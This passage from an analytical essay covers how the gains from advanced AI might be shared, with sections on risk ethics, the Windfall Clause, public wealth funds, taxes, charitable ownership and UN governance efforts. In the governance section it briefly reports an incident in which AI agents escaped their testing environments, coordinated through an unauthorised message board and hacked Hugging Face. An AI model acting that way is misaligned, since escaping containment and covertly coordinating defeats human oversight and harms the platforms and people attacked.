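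Anyone who expects to lose from such changes has a reason to resist them, but this applies more to a billionaire than to the girl. If everyone drew a name from an urn and took that person's place, the poor would gain on average. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who want to help the poor usually want less inequality, not a few poor people swapping places with rich ones. That is true, but continuity only keeps inequality from growing.

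### Epsilon-magnanimity and the $40,000 income

Epsilon-magnanimity is generosity with a very small share of one's resources, named after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. In a very rich world it could be enough, because many values take only limited resources to satisfy. If an extremely rich state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, giving 0.1% instead of nothing would matter enormously, and whether it gave 1% or 10% would matter much less.

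Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. Once the country is rich enough, even slight concern for animals leads the planner to discourage it, which a planner with no concern for them would never do. The most important thing in such a world is therefore to keep generosity from falling to zero.

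Their main example is an income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth, paid for with 5% of world output. They used world output for 2017 and population for 2018. The last column repeats the calculation with round figures for 2026.

| | Original figures | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.6 billion | 8.3 billion |
| World output | $81 trillion | $120 trillion |
| Yearly cost of the income | $304 trillion | $332 trillion |
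| Output at which 5% would cover it | $6.1 quadrillion | $6.6 quadrillion |
| Growth needed | 75-fold | 55-fold |

Adjusting output for lower prices in poorer countries reduces the growth needed today to about 30-fold. Without that adjustment, the economy has to double almost six times. With constant population and prices, this would take about 135 years at 3% annual growth, or 15 years at 30%. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that output could double every year or even every month after machines reach human-level intelligence. If it doubled every year, the income would be affordable in under six years.

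At present, 5% of world output would give each person only about $720 a year, but a much smaller share would do a great deal of good if it went to the poorest people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. Giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $900 billion a year, which is less than 1% of world output. Wars and weak institutions would make the money hard to deliver, but cost alone does not explain why governments haven't tried. Greater wealth makes it easier to afford to give but doesn't make people more willing to, so those who want a guaranteed minimum income should try to secure it before the wealth arrives.

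Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone could get a share if many people with different values each kept some influence, or if a single all-powerful actor happened to be slightly generous. Relying on one ruler's character is much riskier, so broad participation has a practical role in securing a share for everyone. But no amount of wealth can satisfy values that directly oppose each other. Two groups that want opposite laws for the same country cannot both get their way, and neither can two people who each want to be the most powerful.

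### Five arguments for universal benefit

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to material benefit from AI, and their argument does not depend on a danger of extinction or a huge increase in output. Material benefit means receiving something useful, not merely having a theoretical chance to, so a free chatbot would not provide it to a family without electricity. They treat this claim as separate from any right to a say in governing the technology, though they think people probably have that right too.

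The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights relies on a narrower idea, that people have a claim to whatever they need for a minimally decent life, such as food, health care and schooling. If a technology is the best practical way to meet these needs and governments fail to act, the duty to meet them can pass to those who control the technology. This argument is persuasive when one company owns the cure in an epidemic, but it is weaker for AI today, because people do not yet need AI to secure most of their rights. The claim also ends once everyone has enough, so it supports a guaranteed minimum but not a share of the wealth beyond that.

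Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. In its strictest form it requires everyone always to bring about the best possible results, which many philosophers reject as too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a milder principle: people should do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. Building advanced AI costs a great deal, but they argue that the cost is small compared with the possible gain to the world. This reply seems to bring back the demanding principle they wanted to avoid, because almost any sacrifice is small compared with a large enough gain. The milder principle works better after developers have recovered their costs, when sharing more widely may require little sacrifice.

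The argument from luck of birth is that nobody deserves to be worse off because of where they were born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a rich country. Few people would call that fair, but some deny that those who did not cause the unfairness have a duty to correct it. Even if they have that duty, it is unclear why they should share technology rather than send money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that access to technology shapes a country's opportunities for decades, and that rich countries are not sending enough money anyway. The argument also covers fewer people than their claim requires, because it gives no reason to share with people who were born lucky, such as a prosperous Norwegian.

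Shared knowledge could give the Norwegian a claim. AI developers rely on centuries of mathematics, on publicly funded universities and on text that millions of people wrote. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people who merely receive a public benefit have no enforceable obligation to repay it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies are not passive recipients, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. That is a good reply, but it does not settle how much the companies owe or to whom. Miners, teachers and taxpayers all contributed, though many have already received some payment. Young children and people on remote islands may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody can trace each contribution, so the best approach is to make sure everyone benefits. This is a sensible administrative rule, but it does not show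 that each person has earned a share.

The last argument is that if global economic institutions produce unjust results, those who profit from them share a responsibility to improve them. Trade rules, property laws and financial sanctions affect people everywhere, and hardly anyone can opt out. AI companies profit from these institutions through their supply chains, customers and investors. Whether this creates a duty to share across borders depends on where distributive justice applies.

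Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that none of the five arguments is conclusive and rely on their combined weight. Together, the arguments do make it hard to deny that people have some claim, but they support giving different amounts to different people. The human rights argument would direct help to the farmer in Malawi until she had enough, while the argument from shared knowledge might give more to a Norwegian software engineer. Anyone who has to set a budget will need to choose between the arguments.

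### Inventors' rights and incentives

The opposing view is that the people who build a technology are entitled to what it earns because they took the risks and did the work. The same article of the Universal Declaration also protects authors' material interests in their scientific work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others and reject only an exclusive right to benefit. A person's right to control their own body does not obviously allow them to impose a duty on everyone else never to use what they invent. An exclusive right is even harder to defend when the invention depended on other people's work.

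Two of their examples show how many lives can depend on whether an invention is shared. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died whom it might have saved. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the design has since saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

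The seat belt is a poor test of whether companies need incentives, because it cost little to develop and Volvo still made its money from cars. A company that expected to give away a frontier model might never build it. But the need for incentives justifies only enough reward to get the work done. Patents limit the reward to a temporary monopoly and require inventors to publish their ideas in return. If the forceps had been patented on those terms, other surgeons would have learned about them much sooner.

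A modest share could leave recipients better off even if it slowed innovation. If developers had to give away 10% of their gains, and total gains fell by a quarter as a result, recipients would still get 7.5% of the original total. Whether they came out ahead would depend on how much they would have gained anyway from cheaper goods and better medicines. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2% of the total value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers.

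This is the best evidence for leaving distribution to the market, but it comes from a rich country whose consumers could afford the new products. Two billion people still have no internet access, and if AI drives down wages, many others may be unable to buy what it produces. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open the method of sharing, which could be anything from ordinary sales to a trust funded by AI profits.

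### Duties across borders

Some philosophers think distributive justice applies mainly within states. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that the demands of equality arise because a state forces its laws on its citizens in their name, and so owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws create. No world government has this relationship with everyone, so on Nagel's view an American company's wealth may raise questions of justice between Americans without giving Azerbaijanis a claim to an equal share.

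Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the global economy is also coercive and that people have little choice but to take part in it. They add that the world fails to meet even much weaker standards, since about 650 million people go hungry and 150 million children are stunted. The reply does not fully answer Nagel, because trade rules can be coercive without being made in anyone's name. But Nagel also accepted a minimal duty to help people threatened by starvation or easily preventable disease, so the two sides disagree about the wealth beyond what that duty requires.

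Nagel's view implies that giving everyone a say in governing AI might strengthen their claim to a share of its benefits. If governments created a world authority that could set binding limits on everyone and claimed to act for humanity, it might start to resemble a state in the way that matters for distributive justice. People who now have only a humanitarian claim could then demand a fair division of the gains.

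The girl also has a claim because others put her at risk, and this claim does not depend on any of the above. A factory that poisons a river owes something to the people downstream, even if they live in another country. Nozick opposed taxing people to redistribute wealth, but he thought that those who endanger others may have to compensate them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh develop five other arguments and mention the one from risk only briefly, but it is the hardest of the six for opponents of redistribution to dismiss.

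### Whether a share can justify a risk of death

Even if the girl should have a share when developers put her life at risk, giving her one would not necessarily make the risk acceptable. Some philosophers of risk hold that everyone has a right not to be put in danger, and that others may override this right only as part of a fair system that benefits the person endangered. Road traffic roughly fits this description because drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from having roads.

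A share of the gains could help superintelligence meet this condition. Suppose the girl can expect to live another 65 years without the medicine and 1,400 years with it, Bostrom's figure from his comparison with risky surgery. If she gets the medicine, launching superintelligence raises her life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 95%. If she doesn't get it, any risk from the launch makes her worse off.

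However, fairness must require more than passing a test that allows a 95% risk of killing everyone. On the roads, people impose similar risks on each other, and an elected government can set the speed limit. Sharing the gains from AI does not make its risks mutual or put them under the control of an elected government. The surgery comparison also leaves out the basic medical rule that a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds.

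*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends sorting the people concerned by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The head of an AI company has all three roles. The girl only bears the risk, and a share of the gains would make her a beneficiary but give her no part in the decision.

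A fair payment is also hard to determine. Suppose people would accept $1,000 for an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death, which is close to what US regulators assume. Scaling this to a 1% risk gives $100,000 per person, or $830 trillion for everyone alive, about seven times the world's yearly output. People would probably demand more for such a large risk, and many would refuse any sum. The total would be lower if it reflected the smaller sums poor people accept, but then the girl's life would count for less because her family has little money.

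The timing of payment also matters. If developers promise a share only after a successful launch, they pay nothing in the outcome where everyone dies. The girl would get a chance at a share but no compensation for having to take part in their gamble. Paying her beforehand would at least give her something she could use whatever happened. The danger could also recur, whereas a promised share may come only once. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) points out that a 2% risk might seem acceptable for one model, but that if each new release carried the same risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

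Other dangerous industries do not rely mainly on payment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that the public is also the most vulnerable group in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing harm. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to protect the public in those industries, but comparable rules for AI are new or missing. Many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Druzin and colleagues find a duty to regulate AI in international law, and paying people while leaving them in danger would not fulfil it.

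Individual consent cannot fully solve the problem either, because if every person had a veto, one refusal could stop almost any large project, including many that have made the world richer and safer. Häggström instead wants collective consent, which would require democratic elections in which voters understand the risks and AI is a central issue. In his reply to Bostrom, he predicts that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and an elderly or seriously ill person might answer differently. But his guess is a good reason to ask people rather than infer their consent from a calculation of life expectancy.

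People who voted against building superintelligence would still face its risks if they lost the vote. When a city takes a house to build a railway, it must decide lawfully and pay the owner, and doing one does not excuse it from the other. People who face a risk from superintelligence likewise have a claim to both a say in the decision and a share of the benefits. The comparison is limited because the owner can buy another house with the money, while a share of the benefits could not undo a catastrophe.

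## Ways to distribute the gains

Even if everyone has a claim to some of AI's gains, someone has to collect the money and pay it out. The size of that task depends on who would otherwise receive the gains.

### From wages to profits

Companies' income goes partly to workers, as wages, and partly to the owners of capital such as machines and software. AI could shrink the workers' share if it makes people easy to replace. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machines become c times cheaper relative to wages, the ratio of spending on machines to spending on wages is multiplied by c^(σ − 1).

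Suppose a firm spends $60 on wages for every $40 on machines, and the price of machines then halves (c = 2). If σ is 2, the ratio of machine spending to wages doubles, and wages fall from 60% to 43% of the total. If σ is 0.5, the firm still needs people to work alongside its cheaper machines, and wages rise to 68%. A smaller share can still mean higher pay, since 43% of an economy that has grown by half is more than 60% of the old one.

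*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) warns that if AI could do nearly every job, income would move from workers to shareholders, who are already richer on average. A few companies might take most of that income, because large firms can combine data and computing power that smaller rivals lack. Poor countries might also lose the chance to grow by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers.

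American workers' share of income is already at a record low. The US Commerce Department put pay and benefits at 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), the year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

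Most of that fall came before modern AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the decline to 2001 in a November speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The labor share index in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by 1.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, or slightly less than one percentage point of income.

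AI may have contributed to the latest fall in workers' share of income without replacing any workers. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run AI, earned $41.5 billion more in operating income in its latest quarter than a year earlier. Over a full year, that increase would be $166 billion, or roughly half a percent of US national income. Profits from selling chips can therefore lower the workers' share while the buyers are still deciding how to use the chips.

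If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that it rose 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026, an ordinary rate. Indeed's economists see signs of a lasting shift, because businesses keep producing more with about the same hours. But better management or a better match between workers and jobs could also explain this, and nobody has isolated the effect of AI.

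The evidence on gaps between countries is mixed too. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that the AI boom and high energy costs were widening economic divides. The headline figure in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) is less striking given that the 32 largest economies produce well over four-fifths of world output. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) shows that output per person grew by 2.5% in low-income developing countries in 2025, compared with 1.6% in advanced economies. The gains from AI hardware are much more concentrated. The economy of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, grew by 8.7%, while Malawi's economy grew by 2.1%, more slowly than its population.

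These figures show that the owners of a few companies can gain a great deal before productivity rises more generally. They are not evidence that AI has already impoverished workers or poor countries.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever become enormous. The company signs before it has a serious prospect of earning that much. O'Keefe and his coauthors measure the company's yearly profit, before income tax, as a share of world output and offer the following brackets as an illustration. The dollar amounts use the IMF's projection of $126.3 trillion for world output in 2026.

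| Profit as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| 10–100% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more. Tying the brackets to world output keeps ordinary growth and inflation from pushing companies into higher ones.

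Nvidia's net income for the quarter ending in October 2026 was $65.3 billion. Four such quarters would make $261.2 billion, or 0.21% of world output. If Nvidia had signed the clause, it would owe

1% × ($261.2 billion − $126.3 billion) ≈ $1.35 billion

That is about half a percent of its profit, or 16 cents for each person on Earth. Net income is calculated after tax, so it is lower than profit as the clause defines it. Operating income, which was $77.5 billion for the quarter, is closer to that definition, and using it would raise the payment to $1.84 billion.

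In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found that only the oil producer Saudi Aramco was above the first threshold. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world output. Nvidia has since earned well above that share, but it is still far below the bracket where the clause begins to matter.

| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Payment per person on Earth |
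|---|---|---|---|
| $261 billion (Nvidia) | 0.21% | $1.35 billion | $0.16 |
| $1.26 trillion | 1% | $11.4 billion | $1.37 |
| $2.53 trillion | 2% | $264 billion | $32 |
| $12.6 trillion | 10% | $2.28 trillion | $275 |

Nvidia would have to earn almost five times as much to reach the 20% rate. Its net income doubled in the past year, and at that pace it would reach that level in two to three years, though few companies keep doubling their profits for long. A single company would have to earn about $5.7 trillion before its payment covered the $900 billion a year needed to give the world's poorest people $3 a day.

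The brackets also collect far less when several companies share the profits. A company with profits equal to 9% of world output would owe about $2 trillion, but ten companies with profits of 0.9% each would owe only $101 billion in total, although shareholders would have earned just as much. Competition between AI companies would probably help customers by lowering prices, but it could leave a fund for displaced workers nearly empty.

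A company has most reason to sign while success is still unlikely. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year, but they estimated the present cost of the promise at only $650 million, in 2010 dollars. They reduced each payment by a tenth for every year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either sum, given that the biggest corporate donor of 2015 gave away about $450 million in cash.

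The legal argument also depends on signing early. American directors may give away company money if they reasonably believe it helps the company, for instance by winning public goodwill. Courts judge the decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later brought him more than $5 billion. That would have been absurd pay for such a small company if anyone had expected it. But a board that already forecasts windfall profits can't call the clause a cheap promise. Companies may therefore not take the clause seriously until it is too expensive for them to sign.

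The clause also needs rules for spending the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether each country or each person should get an equal share. If $264 billion were split equally among the UN's 193 members, Tuvalu would receive more than $100,000 per person and India less than a dollar.

### Other methods compared

| Method | Who pays | Who receives | Who can change the terms | Does the benefit cross borders? |
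|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Shareholders of companies that sign | People or causes that the distributor chooses | The company and the distributor, if both agree | Yes, if the contract provides for it |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over royalties or shares | Residents, or the government's budget | The legislature | Rarely |
| Tax on profits or computing | AI companies and partly their customers | The government that collects it | The legislature | Rarely |
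| Free or subsidised access | The developer, its paying customers or a government | People with a device and a connection | The provider | Yes, as a service |
| Charitable ownership | Other shareholders, who own less of the company | Causes that the charity's board chooses | The board, within charity law | If the board chooses |
| Founders' pledges | The founders | Causes that the founders choose | The founders | If the founders choose |

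### Public wealth funds and dividends

A public wealth fund owns shares and other investments on behalf of a state or its people. A government could start one by buying shares in AI developers, or by requiring them to hand some over. The fund could then pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska has done with oil money since 1982.

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests them around the world. Politicians may spend the earnings but not the principal. Everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children, gets the same dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

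The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu estimated how Alaska's dividend affected work by comparing the state with a combination of other states whose earlier employment had followed a similar path. They found no effect on total employment, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some Alaskans probably worked fewer hours, while others found jobs because their neighbours had more to spend. Researchers at the University of Alaska estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people out of poverty in a typical year, or about 2% to 3% of the population. These are good results for a modest payment, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if a dividend had to replace most people's wages.

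Alaskans voted to protect the dividend in 1999, when 83% rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the legislature must approve the money annually, like any other spending. Putting the fund in the constitution therefore protected its savings much better than it protected the dividend.

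Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, for a population of 5.6 million. The government spends part of the fund's expected return, about 3% of the fund a year, through the ordinary budget instead of paying dividends to citizens. Because the fund invests only abroad, Norwegians own a small part of Nvidia and most other large companies. Other countries without AI companies could also buy shares, but at prices that already reflect the profits investors expect. Such a fund would insure them against AI turning out more profitable than expected, but buying the shares would not transfer wealth to them. Some countries, such as Malawi, also have no oil money to start one.

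A dividend for the whole world would need a vast fund. If governments owned all of a $5 trillion company and paid out 4% of its value each year, each person would get $24 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year at the same rate, governments would need investments worth about $207 trillion.

But sending smaller sums to poor people abroad is practical. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. Using a randomized comparison of villages, Dennis Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar raised local output by about $2.50 and that prices hardly rose. Sharing across borders is therefore limited mainly by whether those who hold the money are willing to send it.

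### Taxes on profits and computing

A tax would apply even to companies that decline to sign the Windfall Clause. A 10% surcharge on four quarters of Nvidia's operating income would raise $31 billion, about 17 times as much as the clause. *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits. This concern is puzzling, because a government can raise the rate. O'Keefe and colleagues make a better case for the clause. They concede that taxation might be preferable overall, but point out that a clause needs the agreement of a few companies instead of a political majority, and can send money abroad.

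Profit shifting is a more serious problem for taxes. A company can move its patents or software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay the subsidiary for using them, so that the profit appears there. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. AI developers are well placed to do the same, because transferring ownership of a trained model to a foreign subsidiary is easier than moving a factory abroad.

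More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from its main provisions. The Windfall Clause counts a company's worldwide profit, so a company could not reduce what it owes by moving profit between countries. But there are other ways to avoid paying. For example, a developer that spends everything it earns on new data centres may report little profit for years, however powerful it becomes.

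A tax on computing, such as a charge for each hour that an AI chip runs, is harder to avoid through accounting than a tax on profits, because chips sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. But it falls on useful work whether or not that work makes money. A 50% tax on computing would barely affect a hedge fund that earns $100 for every dollar it spends on chips, but it might force a free medical chatbot to close. Companies could also avoid the tax by building their next data centre in another country.

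Whichever tax a government chooses, it will probably spend most of the revenue at home. The largest AI companies are American, so the US government, which closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025, would collect much of the money. A tax could therefore reduce inequality among Americans while widening the gap between the United States and poor countries such as Malawi. Governments of poorer countries could tax sales of AI services to their residents, as some already do with other digital services, though residents might pay much of the tax through higher prices.

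### Free and subsidised access

Developers can also share the technology itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect a mixture of methods, including open release of models, free services, government provision and coordinated action between countries. They argue that new technology can help poor people without some of the conditions and delays that come with foreign aid, and give mobile phones as an example. In the Indian state of Kerala, fishermen began phoning ahead to find the market with the best price for their catch. The economist Robert Jensen found that their profits rose by about 8% while consumers paid about 4% less for fish.

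The fishermen gained because they already had boats and something to sell. Someone who loses a job to an AI model gains much less from being allowed to use it. Access also does nothing for people without electricity, and the provider can withdraw it. Even so, access is the quickest way to spread some of the benefits, because serving one more user costs little and the provider can reach people abroad without a government's help. It works well alongside a cash payment but does not replace lost income.

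### Charitable ownership and founders' pledges

A charity that owns part of an AI company gains as the company grows, without waiting for profits to reach 1% of world output. In OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. It also got the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation appoints the company's directors and promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. If it spent 5% of the stake's original value each year, it would spend $6.5 billion a year, almost five times what Nvidia would owe under the clause.

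OpenAI had previously made a promise more like the Windfall Clause. From 2019 it capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to the non-profit. If an investor's stake had grown a thousandfold, nine-tenths of the money would have gone to the non-profit. The restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The foundation's new stake is worth more than its claim under the caps if OpenAI does moderately well, but it could be worth far less if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, which is when sharing would matter most. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and obtained some conditions, but the people who might have benefited from the caps had no vote on removing them.

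Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. According to its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a special share held through the founders' own company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so the founders can give away most of their wealth without giving up control. The pledges cover only the founders' own shares. If the seven together owned a tenth of the company, 8% of it would go to charity. Beneficiaries usually cannot enforce a pledge like this in court, and the founders decide which causes will benefit.

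Charitable ownership can last a long time. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has controlled a major drug company for decades and uses its income to pay for medical research, though much of that money stays in Denmark. But a charity that depends on one company has a financial reason to want that company to grow. This is awkward for the OpenAI Foundation, which is also supposed to make sure the company puts safety first. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

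### Income without influence

All these methods can make people richer while leaving them dependent on whoever pays. Workers can strike, and governments that rely on taxes from wages have a reason to keep workers productive and reasonably content. A person who lives on an AI dividend has no work to withhold. Alaskans can vote out a governor who cuts their payments, though that power did not prevent the cut in 2016. A Malawian who received money from an American company or foundation would have no vote over who ran it.

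Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that AI is also moving economic and political power from governments to companies. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers counted in 2022, and technology companies' lawyers regularly outmatch the government's. If this continues, governments may be least able to collect a tax or enforce a Windfall Clause when the sums become large.

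O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving recipients some control over the windfall, for example by letting them elect some of the people who distribute it or sue if the distributors misuse it. These rights would help only after the company had paid. A company could instead give recipients voting shares at the start, which would also give them some influence over the company. But O'Keefe and colleagues also want companies to sign voluntarily, and suggest giving the companies some say over how the money is spent. The more control a company has to give up, the less likely it is to agree, so the strongest protections for recipients will probably have to come from law.

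## Which governments take part

Only governments can write into law a promise to share AI's gains or to stay within a limit, and no single government can bind developers everywhere. Governments discuss shared rules in three settings. The first is bodies open to every country, such as the UN General Assembly. The second is clubs of countries that already have similar aims, such as the G7 group of rich democracies. The third is direct talks between the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based.

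Universal bodies have the strongest claim to legitimacy because they include the governments of everyone AI endangers. But they are slow, because members usually look for wording that all of them can accept, and a few unwilling governments can weaken or block a text. A club of countries can agree within weeks, but countries outside it have no say in its rules and may see little reason to follow them. Talks between the United States and China could restrain the most capable systems if just two governments agreed, but would leave out nearly four-fifths of the world's people.

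In September 2024, a UN advisory body reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* that 118 of the UN's 193 members, most of them developing countries, had joined none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. No other country could have done so, because one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, but that restriction does less to explain why 118 countries had joined none. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* adds that people in developing countries are among the most exposed to harm from AI, although they have had the least influence over these frameworks.

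### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also called for inclusive AI and for help building skills in developing countries. But the British government chose the guests, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign. The signatories agreed to study the risks and meet again.

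At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The firmest promise came from sixteen AI companies, which agreed to state what level of risk they would find intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement whose first priority was wider access to AI. The second was AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", so safety had become one of seven qualities. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The United States refused because it thought there was too much emphasis on safety, and its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The British government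 refused because it wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security.

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI with benefits "shared by humanity". The American delegation endorsed it too, although its leader, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios, had told the summit a day earlier, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and required nothing of anyone, so endorsing it did not contradict his statement.

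Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, and the warning of catastrophe was dropped from the declaration. Wider membership does not necessarily explain the omission, because the United States also changed its government between the two summits and each host chose its own theme. Some groups outside government also wanted the focus to change. In its submission to the UN, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked governments to move beyond what it saw as past summits' "narrow focus" on AI safety and deal with harms that people already suffer, such as the exploitation of workers who prepare data for AI. Its criticism fits Bletchley, but the New Delhi summit, held three months before the submission, did not have that narrow focus.

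### A panel and a dialogue for every country

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created by consensus a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The panel finished its preliminary report in three months. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which include the science of AI, economics, security, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel's central warning is that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but may miss their chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive proof. The journalist Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, warned that on the current path humanity will miss AI's promised gains, because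 the forces driving the technology "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

The panel can also work quickly. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. De Mooij (2026) reports in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* that the panel had published an account of the incident by the time the General Assembly opened in September. A government with its own testing institute could perhaps have investigated the incident itself, but Malawi's government could not. The Assembly asked the panel for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, so the panel may not tell governments what to do.

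The UN's Dialogue on AI governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the Dialogue's purpose as making sure that governance reflects the priorities of all nations and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. That statement doesn't mention catastrophe, although safe AI is among the Dialogue's topics. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. That leaves little time to negotiate, since five-minute speeches from 170 governments would alone take about 14 hours.

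### Why access was the common theme

*Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026) examines the statements governments made in Geneva, looking for a shared understanding of the problem to build on. It finds that human rights did not provide one. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights explicitly, but Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries promoting AI skills and infrastructure did not mention them. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries, used none of the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom" in its statement.

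The three scholars also found no common ground on security among the delegations. Many delegations wanted some coordination of rules, but they said very little about where governments should meet to keep AI from endangering peace. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology, along with the ability to set conditions on that access. Ayalew and colleagues think this fits the UN's work on development and could lead to real commitments.

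Governments can easily agree on access to AI because it doesn't require any of them to give up anything they are already doing. Countries without AI industries want the technology, and the United States and China both want to supply it. Limits on frontier models would require those two countries to give something up, and human rights law would constrain many governments at home.

But omitting a topic is weak evidence of opposition to it. A statement on behalf of more than 130 governments can contain only what all of them accept, so one government's objection may explain why human rights are missing. Security was also partly missing because the General Assembly had confined the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI.

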